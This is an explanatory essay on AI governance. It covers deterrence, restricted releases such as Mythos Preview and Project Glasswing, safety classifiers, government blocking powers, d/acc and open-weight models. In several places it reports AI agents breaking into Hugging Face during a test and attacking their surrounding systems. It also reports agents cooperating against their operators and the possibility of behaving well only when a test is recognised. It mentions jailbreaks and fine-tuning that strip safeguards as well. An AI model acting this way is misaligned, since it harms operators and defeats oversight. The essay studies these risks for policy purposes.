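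Threatening to attack a rival's AI data centres has the advantage of not requiring either government to sign anything or admit inspectors. Critics, including researchers at the think tank RAND, doubt that states would know when to attack, and they warn that attacking a nuclear power's data centres could start a war. Radar could detect a missile launch during the Cold War, but there is no comparable signal of a dangerous advance in AI, and experts might disagree about whether such an advance had happened.

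Suppose that a rival is on the verge of superintelligence in 2 percent of years, and that intelligence agencies raise the alarm in 90 percent of those years and 5 percent of the others. The alarm would then be correct in 1.8 percent of all years and false in 4.9 percent. If every alarm led to an attack, almost three out of four attacks would hit a harmless project. If inspections reduced the false alarm rate to 0.5 percent, about one attack in five would be a mistake. Deterrence therefore works better with inspections, even though its appeal is that it seems to make them unnecessary.

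### Surveillance and abuse of power

A government that can see how every large computer is being used can also watch its citizens. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that under Plan A, officials could read nearly everything people ask AI to do, when businesses, political campaigns and private decisions all depend on it. Plan A would allow companies to serve customers without keeping records, but only on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s worldwide, a millionth of the compute on which it would allow record-keeping (the equivalent of 100 billion H100s). Plan A would also ban new advanced open-weight models, so people couldn't avoid monitoring by running a good model at home.

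The Plan A team member who replied said the plan would still work without the ban on open-weight models and with far more private use. He also argued that people would be safer from abuse if many companies in several countries had frontier AI and had to publish how they trained it. But another commenter pointed out that the governments carrying out the plan could keep the inspections and drop the privacy protections. Each government has a strong reason to make sure the other can't cheat on chips, but neither has much reason to protect the other's citizens from surveillance.

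MIRI's halt might intrude less on ordinary users than Plan A. Its inspectors mostly need to know whether chips are training a new model or running an old one, and they may be able to tell without reading anyone's conversations. Under Plan A, inspectors would have to know whether a permitted model was doing forbidden research, which depends on what people ask it. The halt would burden scientists more, because governments would track and question them for as long as it lasted. Scher and colleagues would keep the new powers narrow and have several countries control them. They argue that the current race threatens freedom more, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence.

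### Where American and Chinese talks stand

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. In September they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. According to the official statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese government called it the "AI Dialogue".

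US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that the US and China expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the US restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and China objected. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi called for coordination on safety and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told the regional summit there that he opposed global rules that could hold AI back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

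Trump and Xi agreed to set up basic safeguards for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). None of these commitments limits how capable AI may become or lets inspectors into a data centre. The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December.

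An incident channel would still be useful. OpenAI took days to discover that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. If they had broken into a Chinese power company instead, officials in Beijing could have mistaken the accident for an American attack. Friedman suggests other modest steps, such as governments notifying each other about large projects, testing models for the same catastrophic abilities and allowing limited access to declared civilian data centres.

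Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. This regulation would slow both countries, because Chinese developers learn so much from American ones. American inspectors could also test their methods at home before either government had to let in the other's inspectors.

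## Restricting who may use a model and when

Pacing and treaties mostly limit training. A developer can also finish a dangerous model and then control who uses it. This requires no agreement with China and no new law. The developer gives up some sales and the public waits, but the people who look after banks, hospitals and widely used software get time to prepare before attackers have the same model. Anthropic and OpenAI both tried restricting access in 2026 with models that were unusually good at breaking into computers.

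### How control changes as access widens

A developer's own staff normally use a new model first. Selected outside testers may come next, then vetted organisations, then the public through a service that the developer runs and monitors. Some developers also publish the model's weights (its parameters).

| Who uses the model | What the developer can see | What it can limit | What it can withdraw |
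|---|---|---|---|
| **Its own staff** | Anything it chooses to record | Staff, tasks and internet connections | The model itself |
| **Selected testers** | Their requests and the faults they report | The length and purpose of the test | Their access |
| **Vetted organisations** | Their requests, but not what they do with the answers | Members, permitted uses and functions | Access, but not what members have learned |
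| **The public, through a service** | Requests and suspicious patterns, but often not who is really asking | Topics, countries and volume of use | Any account, or the whole service |
| **Anyone who downloads the weights** | Almost nothing | Almost nothing, beyond licence terms | Nothing |

Monitoring works only if the developer keeps records. Anthropic stores Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get round the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that this policy has done the company some harm with customers.

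Checking who uses a model is harder. ChinaTalk describes a grey market of "transfer stations" that resell access to Claude in China through proxies abroad. Some also sell their users' questions and the answers they receive as training data. Anthropic says that hiding its models' full reasoning and taking other measures may have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, but it expects them to find workarounds.

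Staged release became well known in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing prose. OpenAI at first published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, withholding the full model did much less to prevent misuse, because two recent Brown University graduates had trained their own copy with about $50,000 worth of compute and published it in August.

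OpenAI could not undo any stage of that release, because it published the weights each time. In *Structured Access* (2022), the researcher Toby Shevlane proposed that developers keep the weights and let people use a model only through an interface the developers control. Developers can then tighten the limits on use after discovering a problem. The approach fails if users can modify the model to remove its limits, or learn enough from it to build a copy.

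### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from the public. Nolan (2026) reported that the company was concerned the model could make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. The model was good at hacking because it was good at programming, since a model that can understand and change complex software can also find the mistakes in it. A draft of the announcement had already leaked through a misconfigured publishing system, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*.

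Anthropic gave defenders early access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Its *Project Glasswing* page lists 11 outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

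In June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic chose organisations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most of the new members, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet security requirements before using the model.

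Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker can exploit, rated high or critical) in about a month. Cloudflare, which carries much of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a new version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Mythos Preview also helped one bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

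Most of these figures come from Anthropic and partners who received the model on favorable terms. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models and has no such stake, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. That result also supports Anthropic's decision not to release the model to the public.

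Repairs went much more slowly. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview, which flagged 6,202 vulnerabilities as serious. Security firms and Anthropic's staff checked 1,752 of them and confirmed 90.6 percent as real and 62.4 percent as serious. At that rate, the full list contains about 3,900 serious flaws. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 530 flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75.

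A serious flaw takes two weeks to fix on average, and many open-source maintainers are volunteers. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, 1,596 flaws of all severities had been reported and 97 had been fixed. Anthropic expected many more fixes within the 90 days that the industry normally allows before publishing a flaw.

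### How much can defenders fix before the capability spreads?

The answer depends on the adaptation window, which ends when anyone can download a model with the same skill. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the frontier on average. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute put the gap at four to eight months. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and ChinaTalk cites an Epoch estimate that Chinese models lag by seven months on average.

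Developers have given somewhat longer estimates. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. In November, Amodei said that American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to WPXI. The lag could be shorter for hacking than for general ability, because Chinese developers are closest to American ones in programming, and exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) are programs.

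Suppose that maintainers have to fix the 3,900 serious flaws before downloadable models catch up. They fixed 75 in roughly the six weeks between the launch of Glasswing and Anthropic's update, or about 50 a month. Anthropic reported 530 in that time, or about 350 a month. (Both rates are rough, because Anthropic had begun scanning before the launch and may have missed some fixes.) At a constant rate, maintainers would fix this many in time:

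| Flaws fixed per month | 4-month window | 7-month window | 12-month window |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50** | 200 (5%) | 350 (9%) | 600 (15%) |
| **350** | 1,400 (36%) | 2,450 (63%) | All 3,900 |
| **1,000** | All 3,900 | All 3,900 | All 3,900 |

If maintainers fix 50 flaws a month, a year's delay still leaves 85 percent of them open. A longer delay helps much more when maintainers can keep up with the reports. If they fix 350 a month, each extra month removes another 350 flaws, but doubling their capacity during a four-month delay removes another 1,400. Paying more people to write and check fixes could therefore protect more software than holding a model back a little longer.

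Companies already fix their own code faster than volunteers fix shared code. Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that uses a publicly available model, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks. Many Glasswing partners now also use Mythos Preview to write patches.

A patch protects only the people who install it, and publishing one can show attackers where the flaw was. The industry normally waits about 45 days after a patch before publishing the details, to give users time to update. If a patch has to be out for a month and a half before the capability spreads, maintainers who patch 350 flaws a month can patch 875 in time when the capability takes four months to spread, and 1,925 when it takes seven. Extending the window from four months to seven makes it 75 percent longer but protects users against 120 percent more flaws, because they need the same time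 to update in both cases.

There are certainly more than 3,900 flaws, because Anthropic scanned only a small part of the world's software. But defenders mainly need to fix the ones that a model of Mythos's ability could find, since the first downloadable models to catch up will be about as capable.

The window can also shrink before defenders can use it. If a developer keeps a new model to itself for two months, defenders lose those two months unless the developer looks for flaws on their behalf. Holding a model back lengthens the window only if competitors can't reach the same level independently. Chinese developers would have less to copy in the meantime, but another American company could release an equally capable model with weaker safeguards the next day.

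### Two products from one model

On June 9 Anthropic released one underlying model as two products. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted Glasswing partners, for defence. This let the public benefit from the model's other abilities without waiting for defenders to finish their work. Anthropic has kept the arrangement, and its newest pair in late November was Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

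Fable's most important safeguard is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Attackers and defenders can make the same request, since both need to find security flaws. Anthropic therefore set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, a buffer that its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a safety margin. Someone who gets slightly past the classifiers will then usually get answers only to the harmless requests in that margin.

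A hypothetical example shows why the margin annoys users. Suppose that 100 of every million requests come from attackers. One setting of the classifiers stops 95 of these attacks but wrongly blocks 1 percent of legitimate requests, or about 10,000. A stricter setting stops 99 but wrongly blocks 3 percent, or about 30,000. The stricter setting therefore blocks about 5,000 more legitimate requests for each extra attack it stops. That may be worthwhile if an attack could shut down a power grid, but not if it would only deface a website.

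Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 also passed some requests about advanced AI development to a less capable model without telling users, a practice Anthropic disclosed in the model's safety document. A researcher who got a poor answer could not tell whether the idea was bad or Anthropic had switched models. After complaints, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that the company had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Anthropic now tells users when the classifiers block a request and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

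Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed the opposite restriction: bar the company with the best model from using it for frontier research, and let everyone else do so. That would stop the leader from using its model to pull further ahead, but the frontier would still advance as soon as a competitor used the model to overtake the leader.

### GPT-6 Astra's limited cyber functions

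OpenAI had begun sorting users by trust in February 2026 through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Individuals prove their identity online, companies apply through a representative, and researchers who need the fewest restrictions apply for an invitation-only tier. In April OpenAI expanded the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and gave the top tier a special model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders*. OpenAI admitted far more people than Anthropic did and relied more on verifying their identities.

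OpenAI was more cautious with GPT-6 Astra in September. *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that Astra was the first model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a broad goal. In tests with experts, Astra took control of a computer by getting its browser to open a single file. In another test, it found and used two unknown flaws, which OpenAI began reporting to the software's maintainers.

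OpenAI planned to release Astra to the public with its most advanced cyber functions blocked. A small group of "alpha testers" would get those functions first, and OpenAI would then extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

In tests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would still have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915^10). OpenAI therefore also uses classifiers, refuses more requests from accounts it considers risky, and looks for attackers who spread their work over several conversations.

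### Government power to test and block

Three days after Fable 5 became available, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using it or Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off all users of both models. A legal note on Mondaq described the order as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

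Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. The researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code that exploited one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the exploit, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5.

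Anthropic and the government worked on a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also interrupts ordinary programming more often. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

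Anthropic was not a neutral judge of its own model, and officials who hear of a jailbreak can't immediately tell how serious it is. They can reverse a suspension, unlike a successful attack on a power grid. The main fault was in the procedure. According to Anthropic, the government's letter did not specify the security concern, so the company had to guess what to fix. Anthropic said it supports a government power to block unsafe releases if a law sets out a fair and transparent process.

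Such a process needs a standard for how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The standard would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it enables, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first measure because much weaker models could do the same things. A jailbreak that let a beginner attack many kinds of system in one or two attempts would score high on at least the first three, and could justify an immediate suspension.

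The European Union's AI Act already gives officials a power of this kind. Developers can release a model without permission, but if it poses "systemic risk" they must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk if a model's training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models itself, order a developer to restrict or recall one, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue. A recall can shut down a monitored service in Europe but can't retrieve weights that people have downloaded.

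In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 that would require developers to submit advanced AI to a testing programme at the Department of Energy before deploying it. Developers who ignored the requirement would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. Amodei's June proposal would also make tests compulsory above a certain amount of compute. It lists four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block or reverse a release.

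Testing before release suits downloadable models best, because developers cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. For a monitored service, officials could accept a shorter test if the developer agreed to report problems quickly and withdraw the model when told to. Amodei would allow licensed private testers, who could add testing capacity, but developers might favour the most lenient ones, so the government would have to check the testers too.

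After the June dispute, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with staff and compute for testing. This helps officials judge the safeguards, but the government also has agencies that break into foreign computers, and they may prefer to keep a newly found software flaw secret and use it. A testing body that had to report every flaw to the software's maintainers would help defenders more.

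### Dangers inside the company

Restricting outside access doesn't limit what a model does inside the company that built it. After the Hugging Face break-in, which began in an internal test, OpenAI stopped its frontier models in research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then reviewed each kind of work before allowing it again. It also used the hardest tasks from the test to check whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging unless it behaved well because it recognised the test.

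A long delay before release can increase the danger from internal use, since staff may be using a much more capable model than outsiders have been able to examine. In November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models until its safeguards improved. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that it had delayed internal launches as well as commercial ones. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reported that Anthropic has also built restricted computer clusters for its most sensitive models. These should make theft harder. None of this would stop a company from using a withheld model to build its successor, so the waiting periods Amodei proposes have to cover internal use.

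### Who gets access, and who decides

Organisations that receive a model early to improve their security can also gain a commercial advantage. Mythos Preview was Anthropic's best model for programming in general, so a bank that used it to check its software could also learn to build new products with it before smaller banks had access. Developers can reduce this advantage by allowing only security work during early access and checking usage records for anything else.

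The developers gain too. OpenAI considers sales of defensive tools a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026). A company that warns of a new danger while selling the protection has a reason to exaggerate the danger, and to admit its best customers before the organisations with the greatest need. The UK's tests, however, suggest that the danger from Mythos was real. In *I take responsibility*, Constantin (2026) reported that Amodei has defended Anthropic's record by saying that it held Mythos back for four months and turned away firms under Chinese control. Both choices probably lost Anthropic money.

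Poorer countries are likely to wait longest for access. If developers judged need by the number of people an attack could affect, the power company of a country with 10 million people would rank low, even though losing electricity would be a disaster for that country. The company would benefit indirectly when large software makers fixed their products, but only if its staff could install the updates and the makers still supported the versions it used. A foreign hospital that depends on a restricted American model can also lose it overnight for reasons unrelated to the hospital. After the June order, the first organisations to regain Mythos 5 were all American.

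An international fund could pay for access and for engineers to install the repairs. Developers could also reserve places for countries of any size that run their own essential systems. Private companies would still decide who gets protection first, using criteria that nobody outside them voted for. A public agency could publish the criteria, hear appeals from organisations that developers had rejected, and explain its decisions. But it would be slower than a company, and a government could use it to reward friendly countries.

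Admitting more defenders also makes it harder to keep attackers out. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools, while Glasswing had about 200 members after its June expansion. If one in every 1,000 approved applicants were an attacker, a programme with 200 members would have an 18 percent chance of containing at least one, and a programme with 200,000 members would contain about 200. The larger programme would have to monitor how its members used the model and cut off attackers before they could do much harm.

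## Releasing widely and building defences

Restricting access lets a few companies, and the governments that supervise them, decide who may use the best AI. Some critics think this concentration of power is more dangerous than any harm an individual user could do with a model. They would release AI widely and focus on strengthening society's defences.

Altman made this case at a summit in India in February 2026. According to Forbes India, he said that centralising AI in one company or country "could lead to ruin", and that strengthening society matters as much to safety as making models behave well. Seven months later, OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. The economist Kaushik Basu points out in *Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable?* that the only country to use atomic bombs in war did so while nobody else had them, and that restraint began after its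 rivals caught up. But the Cuban missile crisis also came after the monopoly ended, and deterrence works only against an opponent whom others can identify and punish, so it wouldn't restrain an anonymous group with an engineered virus.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues more convincingly in *d/acc* (2025) that the authority people trust to control a danger is often a source of danger itself. If superintelligence causes a disaster, he thinks a military will most likely be responsible, and governments usually exempt their own armed forces from safety rules. Reserving powerful AI for approved users could therefore leave it with some of the most dangerous users.

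### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They separate invention, which produces better AI methods, from three later steps. Innovation turns those methods into products, adoption is a person's or company's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the spread of adoption through society. Invention can be quick, but the later steps have to wait for people and organisations to change.

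For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely affected measured productivity. Factories gained little from it until their owners rebuilt them around production lines. Safety concerns slow adoption further. Epic, a medical software company, built a sepsis prediction tool that did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One signal it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly predicting diagnoses that doctors had already made. Chatbots have spread faster, but less than the number of users suggests. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, yet it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

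If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, society has decades to adjust, and an unreliable system will fail at small jobs before anyone trusts it with important ones. They think the risks come mainly from how people use AI, so they would regulate its uses more than its development. The Hugging Face break-in is evidence against this view, because it happened during a developer's own test, before any customer had adopted the model.

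Slow adoption is reassuring about jobs, but it also gives little protection against deliberate misuse. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that an attacker can skip the slow work of changing an organisation. A hospital under attack can't skip that work, and its defence is delayed because it needs a budget, trained staff and tested software before AI can protect it.

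### Why they prefer resilience

They propose to deal with misuse through resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and keep working. They prefer this to nonproliferation, their term for limiting who can have powerful AI.

One reason is that a model often can't tell what its user is doing. A fraudster might ask it to summarise an employee's public posts and then write that employee a friendly email, but a marketing agency could make the same two requests. The employee's email filter and browser have a better chance of stopping the fraud, and they work equally well against emails that people write. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which also helps against attackers who don't use AI.

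They also worry that nonproliferation can fail suddenly, for example when somebody steals a model or finds a much cheaper way to train one. A country that had relied on scarcity would then have weak defences. As training gets cheaper, keeping the technology scarce would also require increasingly intrusive rules.

Their precedent is the fuzzer, a program that bombards software with unusual inputs to find flaws. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone can download one. They helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. The precedent is encouraging but incomplete, because a person typically still has to work out how to exploit a flaw that a fuzzer finds, whereas Mythos Preview completed simulated attacks from start to finish.

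Some of the measures they recommend, such as early-warning systems and whistleblower protection, would help however AI develops. They admit that others, including open models and more competition, could make a superintelligence harder to control. Governments have done little even about the uncontroversial measures. Building resilience requires legislatures, agencies and thousands of local bodies to act, while a president can restrict a company with one order.

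In May 2026 they conceded that restricting access to advanced AI might help in the short run, and that testing models before release could give defenders time. They also warned that schools, hospitals and power grids face real risk. In July, Narayanan said in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. An August essay, which the two list in *At a glance*, used two case studies to argue that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. But by early November, Anthropic was telling investors that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, as Mowshowitz reported in *AI #193*. Anyone who adopts their framework now needs a plan in case it stops applying.

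### Defensive technology and d/acc

Narayanan and Kapoor mostly want to strengthen existing defences. Differential technological development, which Bostrom proposed in 2002, would have societies influence the order in which new technologies arrive by speeding up protective ones and delaying dangerous ones. For example, fast vaccine production would arrive before software that could design viruses. This approach doesn't require stopping any technology permanently, but someone has to judge early on which technologies are protective and which are dangerous.

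Buterin's version is d/acc, short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He wants technology that makes defence easier without giving a central authority more power. Cameras in every home might prevent attacks, but they wouldn't meet this standard because whoever watched them would have enormous power.

For biosecurity, Buterin favours wastewater testing to find new viruses, pocket devices that detect them in the air, and vaccine recipes that any modern medical facility could follow. For software, he imagines AI assistants that check formal proofs that privacy tools work. A formal proof shows mathematically that a program meets its specification, which rules out whole classes of flaws but not mistakes in the specification itself.

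Buterin's example for public information is Community Notes on the social network X. Users write corrections to misleading posts, and X displays a note only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it as helpful, so no official has to decide what is true. The main weakness is that a note often appears after most readers have seen the post.

### What cleaner air would do and cost

Buterin also wants filtered indoor air, which works against viruses that nobody has identified yet. Take a classroom of 180 cubic metres whose ventilation replaces the air twice an hour. Two portable purifiers that each clean 360 cubic metres an hour add the equivalent of four air changes, making six in total. If an infected pupil keeps breathing out a virus, it builds up to only a third of its former concentration, and the other pupils' risk of catching it from the air falls by roughly two-thirds. (The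 real reduction is somewhat smaller, because some of the virus dies or settles anyway.)

Now suppose that each infected person infects two others, and that 60 percent of infections happen through shared air in buildings that could have purifiers. Cutting those infections by two-thirds lowers the average from 2 to 1.2:

2 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 1/3) = 1.2

If masks and staying at home prevent a quarter of the remaining infections, the average number of people each case infects falls to 0.9 and the outbreak shrinks. Starting from 100 cases, the tenth round of infection would produce about 102,000 new cases with no measures, 620 with purifiers alone and 35 with all the measures combined. The imaginary 2042 pandemic in Buterin's essay ends similarly, after heavy air filtering and a simple routine that 60 percent of people follow.

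American public schools have about 50 million pupils, or 2 million classrooms of 25. Putting two air purifiers in each classroom would cost $800 million, assuming $200 per purifier, and filters and electricity might add $200 million a year. Also equipping ten times as many rooms in offices, shops and clinics would bring the total to $8.8 billion, plus $2.2 billion a year. That is a small fraction of the trillions that Covid cost the United States. Schools could probably have their purifiers within a year or two, since they only have to be plugged in, but making and installing all 44 million would take longer.

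The plan could still fail if, for instance, teachers switched off noisy purifiers. It would do little against a virus that spreads mainly by touch or within households. A shop that buys purifiers pays the whole cost, while its customers' families and colleagues get much of the benefit, so most shops won't buy them without a subsidy or a building rule. In *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions* (2025), Moulange criticises a similar gap between aims and plans, and calls for a more specific strategy for using AI in biodefence.

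### If there isn't time

Building defences takes years, and AI safety researchers told Buterin that superintelligence might come first. He considers this the most compelling objection to d/acc.

His first response is legal liability, mainly for the people who use AI but also for the companies that build it or offer it as a service. He would consider extending it to the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over while causing a catastrophe, which would give laboratories and data centres a strong financial reason to secure their machines. Liability is weaker against the worst disasters, because no company could pay for the damage and there might be no court left to hear the case.

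If liability proved insufficient, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would need weekly approval from three international bodies to keep working, and any one of the three could shut them down by refusing to sign. At least one body would have no military ties. Each signature would cover every chip or none, so nobody could exempt a favoured company or country. Even a decentralised programme may therefore need central emergency controls.

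Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* answers an earlier AI Futures Project scenario in which AI kills everyone. It argues that a world capable of curing cancer and ageing by 2029 would also have much better defences against engineered diseases. A LessWrong comment on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* objects that AI systems would design those defences too, and in the scenario the best systems are working together, so they could produce defences that don't work. Having more developers might not solve this, because they train their models on similar data with similar methods. The agents that broke into Hugging Face have since shown that AI systems can cooperate against their operators' wishes, although those agents were all copies from one company.

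### The case for open-weight models

Defensive AI is easiest to spread widely if anyone can download the model's weights. Open weights also let independent researchers examine a model's internal workings, which they can do with a closed model only if the developer agrees. More researchers can then look for hidden faults, and developers can't quietly change the model between tests.

Open models also increase competition. If most banks and hospitals depend on the same closed model, one flaw can expose them all, much as computer worms once spread through the many machines running Microsoft Windows. Open models make it easier to switch supplier and usually lower prices. If a model costs $2 to run for a given amount of work, a company that alone controls it might charge $10, but if anyone can run it, competing hosts will push the price towards $2. The original developer then struggles to recover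 the cost of training, so a government or a company with other income may have to pay for training.

Countries also gain some independence. When the US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, foreign users lost both overnight. No foreign government can switch off a model that a hospital runs on its own computers, though the hospital still depends on imported chips and on whoever trains the next version.

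### Releases that nobody can reverse

The same permanence means the developer can't cut off criminals. Users can also remove the safeguards. *BadLlama* (2023), by Pranav Gade and colleagues, describes how less than $200 of extra training effectively undid the safety training of a version of Meta's Llama 2 without damaging its general abilities.

Developers can make safeguards harder to remove by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text relevant to biological weapons. The resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text. But they could still use the missing information when someone supplied it in the prompt. Filtering is also poorly suited to preventing hacking, because the knowledge that helps a model write good software also helps it find flaws.

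Supporters of open release often judge a model by its marginal risk, which is the danger it adds to what people can already do with existing tools. This prevents regulators from blocking a model for repeating information already found in library books. But assessing marginal risk one release at a time can miss a gradual increase. If ten successive releases each raise the chance of a serious attack by 5 percent, no single release looks alarming, but together they raise it by 63 percent. To catch this, regulators would need to compare each model with a fixed starting point as well as with its predecessor.

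One compromise is to offer a new model only through a monitored service until defenders have used it to fix the vulnerabilities it can exploit, and then publish the weights. This suits software, where a fix removes the flaw, but not biological weapons, because nobody can fix the human immune system's vulnerabilities during a delay of a few months.

### Where defenders can keep up

The more damage one successful attack can do, the better a defence must be. A defence that stops 99 percent of attacks has a 63 percent chance of letting at least one through in 100 independent attempts. If each attempt targets a different hospital's records, one hospital loses its records on average, whereas a single successful attempt to start a pandemic can reach everyone.

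| Threat | What helps defenders | What helps attackers |
|---|---|---|
| **Flaws in popular software** | The maker can search its own code and fix every copy | A published fix shows where the flaw was |
| **Old systems in hospitals and power grids** | Staff can isolate the worst machines | Few people can still repair them |
| **Engineered pandemics** | Materials, equipment and practical skill are hard to get | One release can spread worldwide before a vaccine exists |
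| **False information** | Platforms can add corrections and readers can check sources | A lie is cheap and spreads before the correction |
| **AI that escapes control** | Developers can examine it and shut it down | The AI systems that guard it may share its faults |

Recent cyberattacks give mixed evidence on whether defenders can keep up. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #190* that in October a group used ChatGPT to build a complete attack on the Chrome browser in six days, then claimed a $250,000 reward for reporting it. He wrote in *AI #192* that most of the important break-ins so far had come from people testing security, so there had been no major damage, but he did not expect this to last. A week later he reported that thieves had taken billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, could compromise Firefox. Mozilla had early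 access to Mythos Preview, so if GLM-5.3 broke into an up-to-date version of Firefox, even a skilled defender with a head start of several months had not fixed the browser's vulnerabilities in time.

Hurried repairs also cause damage. Common Dreams' *In Praise of the Typewriter* linked recent outages in air travel and Microsoft services to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found in old systems. In *AI #195*, Mowshowitz was sceptical of companies that blamed a rise in incidents on patching or overloaded systems and denied that anyone had attacked them. Outsiders can't tell whether attacks are succeeding or repairs are going badly unless companies have to report what happened and let someone check.

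### Signs that defences are falling behind

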